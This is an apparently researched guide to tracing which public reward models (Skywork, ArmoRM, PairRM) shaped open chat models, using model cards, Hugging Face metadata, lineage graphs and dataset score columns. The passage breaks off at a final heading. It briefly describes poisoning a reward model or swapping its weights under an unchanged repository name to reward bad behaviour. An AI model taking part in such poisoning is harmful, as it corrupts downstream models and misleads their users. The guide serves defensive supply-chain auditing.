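# Tracing which public reward models trained which open chat models

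## How a reward model shapes a chat model, and what counts as a link

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher the more a typical person would like the response. Developers use these scores to train chat models, which are language models that follow instructions and hold conversations. The chat model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chat model more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. Many developers download a reward model that another group has published instead of building their own, usually from Hugging Face, a website that hosts openly available models and datasets.

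Open chat models, whose weights (the learned numbers inside the network) anyone can download, have no standard record of which reward model helped train them. An analyst has to piece this together from the documentation pages of models and datasets, technical reports and training code. This matters partly for security. If someone publishes a reward model, or takes over an existing one, and alters it to score bad behaviour highly, every chat model trained on those scores is at risk, and nobody has a list of those models.

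### What a reward model computes

The Skywork-Reward family, from the company Skywork AI, shows a common construction. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, started from two existing chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B-it (8B and 27B give the size in billions of parameters). They swapped the final layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, for a fresh one that outputs a single number, and trained the result on about 80,000 preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one of them marked as better. Training minimises

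$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one.

Only the difference between a reward model's scores is meaningful. Skywork's model card (the documentation page) for a later version lists scores for two answers to an arithmetic problem in which Jane shares nine apples with her two siblings. The 8B model scores the right answer, three each, at 13.7 and a wrong one at −9.2. The 27B model scores the same two answers at 0.6 and −8.5. A score of 0.6 is therefore good from the 27B model but could well be poor from the 8B model.

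A developer can also prompt a general language model to grade responses instead of using a trained reward model. Such a judge model serves much the same purpose, but an analyst has to look for it differently, because the documents will mention an ordinary chat model and a grading prompt.

The obvious reason to reuse somebody else's reward model is that building one is expensive. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the second generation of the family, and kept 26 million after eight rounds in which human annotators checked samples and language models extended their labels to more data. Anyone can download the result, and the developers of Apertus, a Swiss open chat model in 8B and 70B sizes, used it. They reason in *Apertus* (2025) that a public reward model with high benchmark rankings is good enough for most topics, because nobody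 disputes what makes an answer on them correct, helpful or harmless.

Popular reward models are also often related. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared five models. The most downloaded dedicated reward model among them, an 8B Skywork model, shared training-data lineage with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which came from a different company. A fault in one popular checkpoint (one saved set of weights) can therefore also appear in models built on it or trained on similar data.

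### Five routes into training

In reinforcement learning the reward model runs while the chat model trains. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, works on groups of responses. The chat model writes several responses to one prompt, eight in the runs of *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), and each response $i$ gets a score $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8) + \delta}$$

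where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $\delta$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. (The scores in that study came from reference answers and tests, but a reward model slots into the same place.) Dividing by the spread has an awkward consequence if the scorer is corrupted. Say seven responses tie and the eighth gets a bonus for bad behaviour. The size of the bonus cancels out of the formula, and the eighth response ends up with an advantage of roughly 2.5 whether the bonus was large or small.

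Direct preference optimization, or DPO, has no live scoring. It takes finished preference pairs and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, set out the mathematics: the loss has the same form as the one for training a reward model, except that the score now comes from the chat model itself,

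$$s = \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{now}} - \log p_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here $s$ takes the place of the reward model's score, $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response after that prompt, $p_{\text{start}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, typically a copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant. The formula includes no outside reward model, but the labels for which response in each pair is better often came from a reward model that another team ran months earlier. A corrupted score affects a DPO model only if it flips a label or changes which responses end up in the pairs.

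Offline methods use the reward model's actual scores, computed before training starts. The Apertus developers ran Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B over a fixed set of responses and trained with an algorithm called QRPO (quantile reward policy optimization). For each prompt, they also scored ten reference responses from their own model as it stood before this stage. They then replaced each raw score with a rank, the share of the ten reference responses that scored no higher. A response that scores at least as high as seven of the ten gets 0.7, and training raises its probability accordingly. As with GRPO, the size of a corrupted bonus has little effect beyond how many of the ten reference responses it moves a response past. For comparison, the team also trained with DPO on the same scored pairs. The two methods did about equally well at 8B, and QRPO did better at 70B.

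A developer can also use a reward model to select training data. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N, and trains the chat model to imitate it. The Magpie datasets use a variant that yields preference pairs. According to Liu and colleagues, an older public reward model, ArmoRM, scored five responses per prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. If a company uses best-of-N only when serving users, the chat model's weights don't change, so the reward model has played no part in training.

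Reward models also filter instruction data, the example prompts and answers that a chat model learns to imitate early in its post-training. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) report that ArmoRM scored or filtered part of the data behind SmolLM2-Instruct, a small chat model from Hugging Face. They found this link, which can't be learned from the final model card alone, using ModSleuth, their AI system that builds dependency graphs from public documents.

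| Route | When the reward model runs | Where evidence would sit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring during reinforcement learning | During training | Training config or launch command; technical report |
| Labelling pairs for DPO | Before training, often by another team | Dataset card; labelling script; score columns in the dataset |
| Scores for offline training | Before training | Technical report; scoring script; stored scores |
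| Best of several responses | Before training | Sampling script; dataset card; leftover scores |
| Filtering instruction data | Before training, sometimes several datasets upstream | Data-processing code; card of the dataset or of its parent |

A reward model can shape a chat model in different ways, depending on how it is used. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, uses one scoring system both to label pairs for DPO and to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

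Only reinforcement learning requires the training run to call a reward model. On every other route, the training code just reads a file. A DPO run, for example, loads a dataset, a chat model and usually a frozen copy of that model. An analyst who finds no reward model in that code may wrongly conclude that the chat model does not depend on one, although a reward model may have been used to build the dataset. This is probably the easiest mistake to make when tracing these links.

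*SimPO* (2024), which introduces a preference-training method related to DPO, shows that a reward model can be replaced without any visible change in the training code. Its first experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct used a reward model called PairRM to rank candidate responses. An appendix describes version 0.2, which used ArmoRM instead, with new values for two hyperparameters and the rest unchanged. Performance rose markedly. Both versions used the same algorithm, but a corrupted ArmoRM would have affected only version 0.2.

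A dataset's name also doesn't identify the source of its preference labels. GPT-4 supplied the original labels in UltraFeedback, a popular collection of about 64,000 prompts with rated responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) relabelled the pairs with PairRM so that all its training data would have the same annotator. A model described as "trained on UltraFeedback" could therefore have been trained on either set of labels.

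### What counts as a link

A link is a documented use of a particular reward model to make a particular chat model or its training data. A usable entry records both models, how the reward model was used, and the passage or line of code that shows it. A mention in a related-work section or a row in a benchmark table does not count as a link.

Adhikesaven and colleagues define a link more formally. A direct dependency is any upstream model or dataset that affects the target model's training or weights. An indirect dependency never enters training but substantially influences the developers' decisions. Examples include a model that grades finished checkpoints, a trial run used to settle a design choice, and a recipe adopted from earlier work. The definition excludes baselines and general citations. All five routes above are direct. A reward model used only for evaluation is indirect, because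 its scores may have led the developers to prefer one version of the chat model over another but were not used to train it.

Some links can be hard to classify as direct or indirect. For example, a team might train twenty checkpoints without a reward model, then release the one that a corrupted reward model ranks highest. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, so the reward model affects which weights are released. "Indirect" still seems the right label, because choosing one of twenty checkpoints shapes the released model far less than thousands of training updates would. Such a case should be noted but not counted among the exposed models.

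ModSleuth's ten types of direct relationship include "generated_by", "filtered_by" and "trained_from", but none for supplying rewards during reinforcement learning, even though the definition of a direct relationship plainly covers that use. Anyone using these graphs to look for reward models should therefore read the free-text description attached to each relationship and not rely on the label.

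Under this definition, anything that shaped a direct dependency is also a direct dependency. This matters because some reward models inherit weights or labels from other models. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, one of the baselines in *AdaJudge* (2026), is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B with a new scoring head. The labels for 59,539 of the 81,973 preference pairs (73%) in the original Skywork dataset came from ArmoRM.

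Those labels connect ArmoRM to Apertus through several steps. A cleaned version of that dataset seeded the collection behind the second Skywork generation, and a model from that generation scored the Apertus training responses. ArmoRM therefore formally counts as a direct dependency of Apertus, but the connection is weak in practice, because human annotators and language models rechecked the seed data, which was about 0.3% of the size of the final 26 million pairs. It makes sense to reserve the word "link" for the reward model that scored the chat model's own responses or training data, and to store more distant ancestors separately, with the number of steps between each one and the chat model.

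### Why the exact version matters

An attack on a reward model corrupts a particular set of weights, but one model name can refer to several sets. On Hugging Face, each model has a repository, and each saved change creates a revision with its own hash. The commit history of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (Skywork, 2024) lists nine revisions, all from October 2024: an initial commit, one upload of files, and seven edits to the README. If an attacker now replaced the weights, the tenth revision would be corrupt and the earlier ones clean, all under the same name. The sample code on the model card loads the model by name without specifying a revision, which fetches the newest one by default. Developers who ran that code before and after the attack would therefore get different weights but report the same model name.

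Few descriptions come anywhere near that precision. Often they name only a family, and the Skywork family is crowded. Four of its reward models start from the same 8B Llama model:

| Repository | Training pairs | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 81,973 | 92.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | about 77,000 | 93.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 26 million | 96.4 |
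| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 26 million, plus discarded pairs with their labels flipped | 97.8 |

"v0.2" and "V2" are different generations, about nine months apart. Skywork trained v0.2 after removing 4,957 of the original pairs because their prompts overlapped with RewardBench, and it now recommends v0.2 to anyone who evaluates on that benchmark. The cleaned dataset kept "80K" in its name. Skywork also publishes a separate line of judge models that compare two responses directly, including Skywork-Critic-Llama3.1-8B, so "the Skywork 8B model" could mean any of five models.

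A citation may not identify the exact reward model. The 2024 report covers the original and retrained models in two sizes each, so a citation of the report alone could refer to any of four checkpoints. Its results table labels the retrained pair "Decontaminated", while the repositories use "v0.2". A citation can also point to the wrong generation. Haldar and colleagues scored their training data with "Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B" but cited the 2024 report, which appeared before that model existed. The name is better evidence because it matches exactly one repository and old bibliography entries are often reused, but the record should include the conflict.

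Adhikesaven and colleagues organize references to models in what they call an identity lattice. Each model family has a root node for vague references. Below it are nodes for partly specified references, described by whatever details the evidence supplies, such as family, size and training stage. The leaves at the bottom each correspond to a specific web address or release identifier. Each claim attaches to the most specific node its evidence supports. Merging every "Skywork" mention into one node would lose real distinctions, and treating each spelling as a separate model would scatter the evidence for a single checkpoint.

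The name "Skywork-Reward" covers twelve published checkpoints, four from 2024 and eight from 2025. "A Skywork reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B" narrows it to four, and adding "second generation" narrows it to two. Only the full repository name identifies a single checkpoint, and security work also needs the revision. If one checkpoint turns out to be corrupt, a chat model is possibly exposed if its claim gives only a broader description that includes that checkpoint. An analyst should neither count it as a confirmed case nor drop it.

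### What a trace can return

For any given chat model, a trace ends in one of five ways.

- Exact checkpoint named. The developers identify a single repository, as the Apertus team did with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Ideally they also give the revision. The Apertus account of alignment training has no hash, so the repository's history and the date of training have to supply it.
- Family only named. The developers write something like "a Skywork reward model", and the claim stays at a higher node of the lattice.
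- Unreleased in-house reward model. Liu and colleagues mention two stronger versions that they held back for further testing, and a chat model trained with one of those would belong here. Nobody outside could have downloaded or replaced such a model, though it may itself descend from a public one. In-house origin alone is not enough for this outcome. NVIDIA developed its own reward model for Nemotron-3-Super, starting from a Qwen3 model, but gave it a public card, so an analyst can name it.
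- Another signal used. The developers state that the feedback came from a judge model or an automatic check such as a unit test. The training scripts for some Olmo 3 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, call Qwen3-32B as a judge on prompts that have no checkable answer.
- Silent. The public documents do not establish which reward model the developers used, or whether they used one. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model may appear to have few or no dependencies merely because its makers disclosed little.

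One chat model can have more than one of these outcomes. The Apertus developers, for example, used the Skywork model only for uncontroversial prompts. For moral, political and social questions, they had Qwen3-32B grade responses from 1 to 9 against a charter of Swiss constitutional values. It is safer to record an outcome for each training stage, and for each dataset within a stage, than to record a single outcome for the whole model.

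The outcome also depends on how far the analyst looked. An analyst who reads only the model card of SmolLM2-Instruct will record the model as "silent", even though its instruction data can be traced back through the processing pipeline to a named repository, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. A "silent" entry is therefore of little use without a list of the documents the analyst opened.

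## What model cards and Hugging Face metadata record

The natural place to start a trace is the chat model's page on Hugging Face, which displays the model card, a text file named README.md. The file opens with a header of labelled fields in a simple format called YAML, followed by free text. Hugging Face uses the header to build search filters and links between pages, so a program can compare millions of models without processing the free text. The header has fields for the model a developer started from and for the training data, but none for a reward model.

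### The fields that bear on lineage

Six of the fields described in Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the official guide to the header, can help with a trace. ("The Hub" is Hugging Face's name for its hosting site.)

| Field | Contents | Use in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| `base_model` | Repository name of the starting model, or a list of names | Leads to the parent, whose card may have more detail |
| `base_model_relation` | `finetune`, `adapter`, `quantized` or `merge`; the Hub infers a value if the developer gives none | Separates further training from mere copies |
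| `datasets` | Repository names of training datasets | Leads to preference pairs that a reward model may have labelled |
| `new_version` | Repository of a newer version | Helps to tell releases apart |
| `tags` | Any labels the developer adds, plus automatic ones such as identifiers of linked papers | May give the training method |
| `buckets` | Storage areas linked to the model | Could contain training files |

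An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. A quantized model is a copy stored at lower numerical precision, and a merge combines the weights of several models. Quantizing normally involves no new preference training, so an analyst who starts from a quantized copy should follow `base_model` back to the original before looking for a reward model.

Developers can also follow Hugging Face's other guidance without naming the reward model in the card. The *Annotated Model Card Template*, which covers the card's free text, has an entry for "Finetuned From Model" and sections for training data and training procedure. The *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends filling in `datasets` and `base_model`.

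Developers can add their own fields to a model card's metadata. In the GitHub thread *Model Card* (2024), Hugging Face staff turned down a request for more detailed entries in `base_model` and `datasets` because the change would break other software that reads them. They suggested a custom field instead, and said Hugging Face could support it properly if a standard emerged. A developer could therefore already write `reward_model: Skywork/Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B` in a header. Without an agreed name, though, other developers might call the field `rm` or `scorer`, and no filter would find them all.

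Listing the reward model in `base_model` alongside the starting model would probably lead software to wrongly treat the chat model as a blend of the two, because a list in that field usually signals a merge. Something similar already happens in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which gives NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B as an example of a merge because it has several parents, including an image encoder and a chat model. Eagle uses these as separate components and does not average their weights.

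The header also can't identify an exact version, because `base_model` and `datasets` hold repository names without a revision. In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that Hugging Face require a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, for every base model. The `new_version` field doesn't fill this gap. Chen and colleagues found it in only 1,899 repositories, about 0.1% of the Hub, while 8% of models had substantive updates after release. The field points to a different repository, so developers who replace weights in place may have no reason to fill it in.

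### Two automatically generated cards

Many developers don't write their own model cards. TRL, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning language models and training them on preferences, can generate a card from a training run. The card for trl-lib/Qwen2-0.5B-OnlineDPO is a good test of what generated cards include, because online DPO needs a scorer. Unlike in ordinary DPO, the chat model writes pairs of responses during training, and the scorer picks the better one in each pair.

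Hugging Face's *Model Card for Qwen2-0.5B-OnlineDPO* lists the starting model (Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct), the training method and the exact versions of five software packages. It also links to a run log but does not mention a reward model or a dataset.

The best candidate for the reward model is trl-lib/Qwen2-0.5B-Reward, which appears in a training example in the TRL documentation. The example, in the October 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, loads that reward model with the same starting model and prompts from trl-lib/ultrafeedback-prompt. The card records a development version of TRL 0.12, from about the same time.

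It is still only a candidate, because the example kept changing. Around TRL 0.27, the *Online DPO Trainer* page used PairRM as the scorer and saved its output under the published model's name, "Qwen2-0.5B-OnlineDPO". (TRL calls PairRM a judge, although it is a trained reward model.) In version 1.3.0, the example used a reward model again and linked to the published model as its result. An analyst who read only the 0.27 page would probably credit the wrong scorer.

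Another model from the same developer is evidence that the first was not trained with PairRM. qgallouedec's *Model Card for Qwen2-0.5B-OnlineDPO-PairRM* describes a model with the same starting model and almost the same name. The developer would have had little reason to add "PairRM" if the plain version had used it too. The second card's header also lists the dataset, which is missing from the first card's header even though the same developer used the same library for both models.

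The first card's citation for online DPO could also mislead readers into expecting a judge model, because in the cited paper a prompted language model picks the better response. TRL's implementation used reward models, according to the October 2024 documentation. Based on all this evidence, the analyst should record a probable link to Qwen2-0.5B-Reward and check the run log next.

The missing name was probably available to the software, because in the example script the developer passes the reward model directly to the trainer, which also produces the card. A small change to the card template could therefore document many future links with almost no extra work for developers.

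An older card in the trl-lib collection, Hugging Face's *online_dpo*, has less information and describes a Pythia model as "trained from scratch on an unknown dataset", which is almost certainly false. Online DPO needs a model that can already write responses worth comparing, so nobody would run it from scratch. The older template printed that phrase whenever the software had no recorded name for the starting model, so the phrase is equivalent to a blank field.

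This card links to a run log and lists training settings. The settings don't match the TRL documentation's commands for training three Pythia models, each with a named reward model, such as trl-lib/pythia-1b-deduped-tldr-rm. All three commands use a learning rate of 0.0000005 and, on the eight GPUs described, a total batch size of 128, whereas the card records a learning rate of 0.000003 and a batch size of 512. The model therefore came from a different run, possibly with a different reward model.

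Such cards are common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found the phrases "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the cards of about 30% of derived models. The true share of automatically generated cards is probably higher, because newer TRL cards can lack both phrases. The Pythia card would count towards the 30%, but the Qwen card would not. Laufer and colleagues also found that a parent model's card is on average roughly twice as long as its child's, so moving up one generation often gives the analyst more to read.

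### Searching for chat models from the other end

An analyst can also start from a reward model or a dataset and look for the chat models that used it. Hugging Face's *Search the Hub* explains how to filter models with a Python library. Here are three such queries:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi
api = HfApi()

# 1. Models whose header lists a particular dataset
api.list_models(filter="dataset:trl-lib/ultrafeedback-prompt")

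# 2. Models tagged as trained with TRL's online DPO
api.list_models(filter=["trl", "online-dpo"])

# 3. Models with "Skywork-Reward" in the repository name
api.list_models(search="Skywork-Reward")
```

The first query finds chat models through their training data. The second finds models whose training needed a live scorer, but doesn't identify the scorer. The third searches for Skywork-Reward only in repository names, so it returns the reward models themselves and copies of them, not other models that mention Skywork-Reward.

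To search the text of cards, an analyst needs the website's full-text search. According to Hugging Face's *Search*, this covers model cards, dataset cards and one code file from each Space (a hosted demo). Searching dataset cards as well as model cards for the reward model's name can help. If a dataset card credits the reward model, the analyst can put that dataset's name into the first query to list chat models that may depend on the reward model.

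According to Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions*, the Hub tags any model whose card links to an arXiv paper, and users can filter by that tag. An analyst could use the tag to list every model whose card links to a reward model's technical report. The analyst would then need to read each card, because a developer may cite the report only for a benchmark comparison.

These searches all miss a lot. The full-text search doesn't cover technical reports, run logs or most training code. It can't find anything about a model with no card, and Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67.04% of models. Searching for a full repository name also misses vaguer descriptions such as "a Skywork reward model".

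The dataset query depends on a field that developers usually leave empty. Chen and colleagues examined 378 models sampled from the most-downloaded 10% of text-generation models, and only 11 of the 41 marked as fine-tunes listed a dataset. If that is typical, the query finds about a quarter of the fine-tuned models it should. They also report that 76.8% of models needing a dataset entry lacked one, but that group seems to include many quantized copies, which normally use no new training data. The 41 fine-tunes are therefore a better guide here, despite the small sample.

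For a thorough search, an analyst can scan the cards offline. Laufer and colleagues published the text of every card on the Hub, a collection of about 10 GB. An analyst can search a local copy for partial names, old names, misspellings and custom header fields. The collection dates from 2025, so covering newer models requires a fresh download.

### What the Hub-wide lineage graphs cover

Several research groups have combined metadata from across the Hub into lineage graphs, which connect each model to the models it came from. Most of these graphs record only where a model's weights came from. A reward model influences a chat model without passing on any weights, so most of the graphs don't link a corrupted reward model to the chat models it helped train.

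Laufer and colleagues built their graph to study how traits such as licences and languages change from parent to child. It covers 1.86 million models, and its links come from `base_model` tags. Chen and colleagues studied how risks might spread through 1.82 million models with about 0.54 million recorded relations. Wei and colleagues started from 2.56 million records in February 2026. They checked backup fields for models without a `base_model` tag and discarded links whose type was unclear. Their final network has 685,139 models and 682,785 links.

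All three graphs can include reward models, but they do not link a reward model to the chat models it helped train. Skywork's first 8B reward model, for example, is a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A chat model fine-tuned from the same Llama model would appear as its sibling, with no link between the two even if the reward model had scored every response used to train the chat model.

A reward model's descendants in the graph are quantized copies and other reward models built on its weights, such as URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B. The graph doesn't list the chat models trained with the reward model, but the descendants are useful to know because developers may have trained chat models with them too.

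This gap also affects measures of a model's importance. Wei and colleagues score each model by counting new models over the 90 days after its release:

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{X - Z}{X + Y + Z}$$

Here $X$ is the number of new models that build on the model but not on its parents, $Y$ the number that build on both, and $Z$ the number that build on its parents but not on it. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A score near 1 means later developers switched to the new model, and a score near −1 means they stayed with its parents. The average across 29,286 models was −0.53. Models with no descendants were left out, so a reward model that a hundred teams had used for training would get no score if nobody had fine-tuned, quantized or merged it.

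Chen and colleagues tested 75 pairs of base and fine-tuned models for risks such as jailbreaks. They put 40 of the pairs in an "Others" group, which combined reinforcement learning and DPO with cases that had incomplete metadata. They argue that Hugging Face needs more relation types and suggest pruning, distillation and format conversion. They don't suggest types for scoring or labelling, so the expanded scheme would still have no way to record a link to a reward model.

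*HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the four that also includes datasets. It connects 334,020 models and 68,634 datasets with 462,524 links. The graph can show that a chat model used a certain preference dataset, but it can't link that dataset to the reward model that labelled it, because it has no relation for labelling.

Rahman and colleagues also extracted relationships from card text, using terms such as "fine-tuned from" and "train". This method might pick up a phrase like "trained with Skywork-Reward", but the graph would then show the reward model as an ordinary parent. The dataset links also need checking, because Mistral-7B-v0.1, a language model, tops the study's list of datasets used to train the most models.

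| Study | Snapshot | Relations recorded | Can it show a reward-model link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | Fine-tune, adapter, quantized, merge | No |
| Chen and colleagues | June 2025 | Fine-tune (including adapter), quantized, merge | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | June 2025 | The same four as Laufer, plus links to and between datasets | Only the step from chat model to dataset |
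| Wei and colleagues | February 2026 | Fine-tune, adapter, quantized, merge | No |

The graphs also differ widely in coverage. Chen and colleagues counted 540,838 derived models on June 25, 2025. *HuggingGraph*, built from data collected five days later, has 305,636. The largest family in *HuggingGraph* contains 7,544 models descended from Llama-3.1-8B, while Chen and colleagues found 32,497 built directly on Qwen1.5-0.5B. Most of this variation presumably comes from how the teams collected their data. An analyst who finds no link in one graph should check another, and then the model's own page.

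The links that exist are fairly reliable. In the sample of 378 popular models, 177 had a declared parent, and Chen and colleagues judged 172 of those entries correct. Of the 201 models without a declared parent, 79 came from another model. Google's gemma-2b-it, for instance, had no link to its base model. The metadata correctly linked 172 of 251 derived models, or 68.5%. Coverage is probably worse among less popular models, whose developers have less reason to maintain a card.

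Lineage graphs are more useful once other evidence has shown that a particular chat model is exposed. An analyst can then follow `base_model` links to find fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies that inherited its weights. If the figures from that sample hold more widely, the links would still miss about a third of the models derived directly from the chat model, along with any later descendants connected only through those missing models.

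## Following reward scores through datasets

When a chat model's page lists a dataset, the analyst finds out what scored, ranked or filtered it. The analyst then checks the dataset's own sources in the same way, because the scoring may have happened one or two datasets earlier. This method finds links on the four routes where the reward model was used only before training began.

### Signs of a reward model in a dataset

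The quickest sign is a reward model's name in a dataset's title. The model card *Llama-3.1-8B-Magpie-SFT-500K-UltraDPO-02* describes a chat model trained with DPO. Its first line names the starting model and the dataset, princeton-nlp/llama3-ultrafeedback-armorm, but its section on training data contains only "More information needed". The dataset's title suggests that a Llama 3 model answered UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM scored the answers. That fits version 0.2 of the *SimPO* experiments, which used ArmoRM to rank responses. Without such support, a title doesn't establish which reward model was used, and this one doesn't identify the ArmoRM checkpoint.

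The evaluation results on the same card include "Rewards/chosen: -2.2584" and "Rewards/rejected: -2.9580", which an analyst could mistake for reward-model scores. In a DPO run, these figures are averages of the quantity $s$ defined earlier, which comes from the chat model's own probabilities. They would appear even if people had labelled every pair.

Columns of scores in the dataset itself are better evidence. In the Magpie preference datasets, as Liu and colleagues described them in 2024, each pair comes with ArmoRM's scores for five candidate responses and a task category such as maths or planning. But other things produce scores too:

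- Human annotators rated the responses in HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness.
- Classifiers rate web pages. The team behind *YuLan-Mini* (2024), the technical report on a small Chinese-English model, used one that measures educational value and dropped pages scoring 1 or 2.
- Judge models grade examples. For the later chat version, described in the model card *YuLan-Mini-Instruct*, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct graded training examples from 1 to 5 on three qualities.

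The range of the scores can help to tell these apart. Whole numbers from 1 to 5 suggest a person or a judge model. Skywork's first-generation 8B reward models and ArmoRM seem to use very different scales. Skywork's card shows scores of 13.7 and −9.2, while Liu and colleagues could realign ArmoRM's scores across datasets by subtracting only 0.05 or 0.1. For a firmer answer, the analyst can run the suspected reward model on a few dozen rows. If the new scores match the stored ones to within rounding, that checkpoint almost certainly produced them.

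A dataset card may also give the selection rule, such as a minimum score or a top percentage. If it doesn't, the script that built the dataset may include it. The SmolLM2 team, for example, built its new instruction datasets with Distilabel, a library for writing data-generation pipelines as code. A Distilabel script can contain the full repository name of a scorer that the paper mentions only by its short name.

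### When a score column proves use

A score column proves that someone scored the rows, but not that the scores affected any model's training. Researchers sometimes add reward scores to old preference datasets to check the labels. Those scores had no effect on chat models trained on the data before the scores were added.

For preference pairs, there is a simple test of whether the scores decided the labels. If the dataset keeps all the candidate responses and their scores, the analyst can check how often the chosen response is the highest-scoring one and the rejected response the lowest-scoring. Column names vary, so the ones below are placeholders:

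```python
def label_follows_score(row):
    scores, texts = row["scores"], row["responses"]
    best = texts[scores.index(max(scores))]
    worst = texts[scores.index(min(scores))]
    return row["chosen"] == best and row["rejected"] == worst

share = sum(label_follows_score(r) for r in rows) / len(rows)
```

With five candidates and labels unrelated to the scores, about one row in twenty would pass by chance (1/5 × 1/4). If the labels came from a different but competent scorer, more rows would pass because good scorers tend to agree, but many would still fail. A pass rate close to 100% is strong evidence that the labels came from these scores.

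Filtering is harder to confirm. If the scores stop abruptly at some value and the parent dataset has many rows below it, somebody probably applied a threshold. But filtering doesn't always leave an abrupt stop. For the Skywork training data, Liu and colleagues averaged the ArmoRM scores of the two responses in each pair, subtracted a correction for some datasets, and kept the top 30% of maths pairs, the top 30% of coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. A plot of the chosen responses' raw scores wouldn't show these cut-offs clearly, but comparing the rows with those in the parent dataset would at least show that many were missing.

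Even if a reward model clearly shaped a dataset, the chat model's developers may not have used the part it shaped. They may have taken only the prompts, or replaced the labels, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* did with UltraFeedback. Conversely, a developer can filter by a score column that the dataset's maker left unused. The analyst therefore also needs evidence of how the chat model's developers used the dataset, such as a description of the data preparation or the code that loads the dataset.

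| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Labels follow the stored scores in nearly every row | The scores set the labels |
| Scores stop at a value that the parent dataset goes well below | Somebody filtered by score |
| All of the parent's rows remain, with scores added | The scores were available, but this dataset's maker did not filter by them |
| The card gives a scoring rule, but the scores are missing | Use, on the developer's word |
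| The chat model's loading code filters on the score column | Use by the chat model's developers, whatever the dataset's maker did |

### From ArmoRM to SmolLM2-Instruct

ArmoRM is linked to SmolLM2-Instruct through smol-magpie-ultra, part of the model's instruction dataset, SmolTalk. The model card alone doesn't show this link, but the technical report, *SmolLM2* (2025), documents most of the chain and calls that part of the dataset MagPie-Ultra.

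| Step | What the report establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM scores MagPie-Ultra | The team scored conversations for "quality-based filtering" | The threshold, and how many rows it removed |
| MagPie-Ultra enters SmolTalk | It supplies 431,000 of about 1.1 million examples (39%) | Whether the team also left out rows for other reasons, such as balance |
| SmolTalk trains the 1.7B model | The model learned to imitate these examples over two passes | Nothing important for this trace |
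| DPO produces the Instruct model | The team trained on UltraFeedback for two more passes | Which version of the UltraFeedback labels |

The report refers to the scorer only as "ArmoRM" and cites two papers. The exact repository name, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, comes from the data-processing pipeline that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced. An analyst with only the report should record "ArmoRM, checkpoint unspecified".

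MagPie-Ultra began as about a million three-turn conversations written by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Roughly 569,000 of these are missing from SmolTalk, but ArmoRM did not remove them all. The team also used two smaller Llama models to filter the instructions for quality and safety, and a fourth model helped to remove near-duplicates.

The chain also differs between models in the family. For the 360M and 135M versions, the team used a reduced SmolTalk without function-calling tasks or the harder MagPie-Ultra examples. These models also depend on ArmoRM, but through a different set of rows, so each size needs its own entry.

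A reward model may also have influenced training through the final DPO stage. *SmolLM2* cites the original UltraFeedback paper, which suggests it used GPT-4's labels, but doesn't give a repository name that would rule out a relabelled version. The entry should stay open until a training config or dataset link shows which version was used.

### From ArmoRM to YuLan-Mini-Instruct

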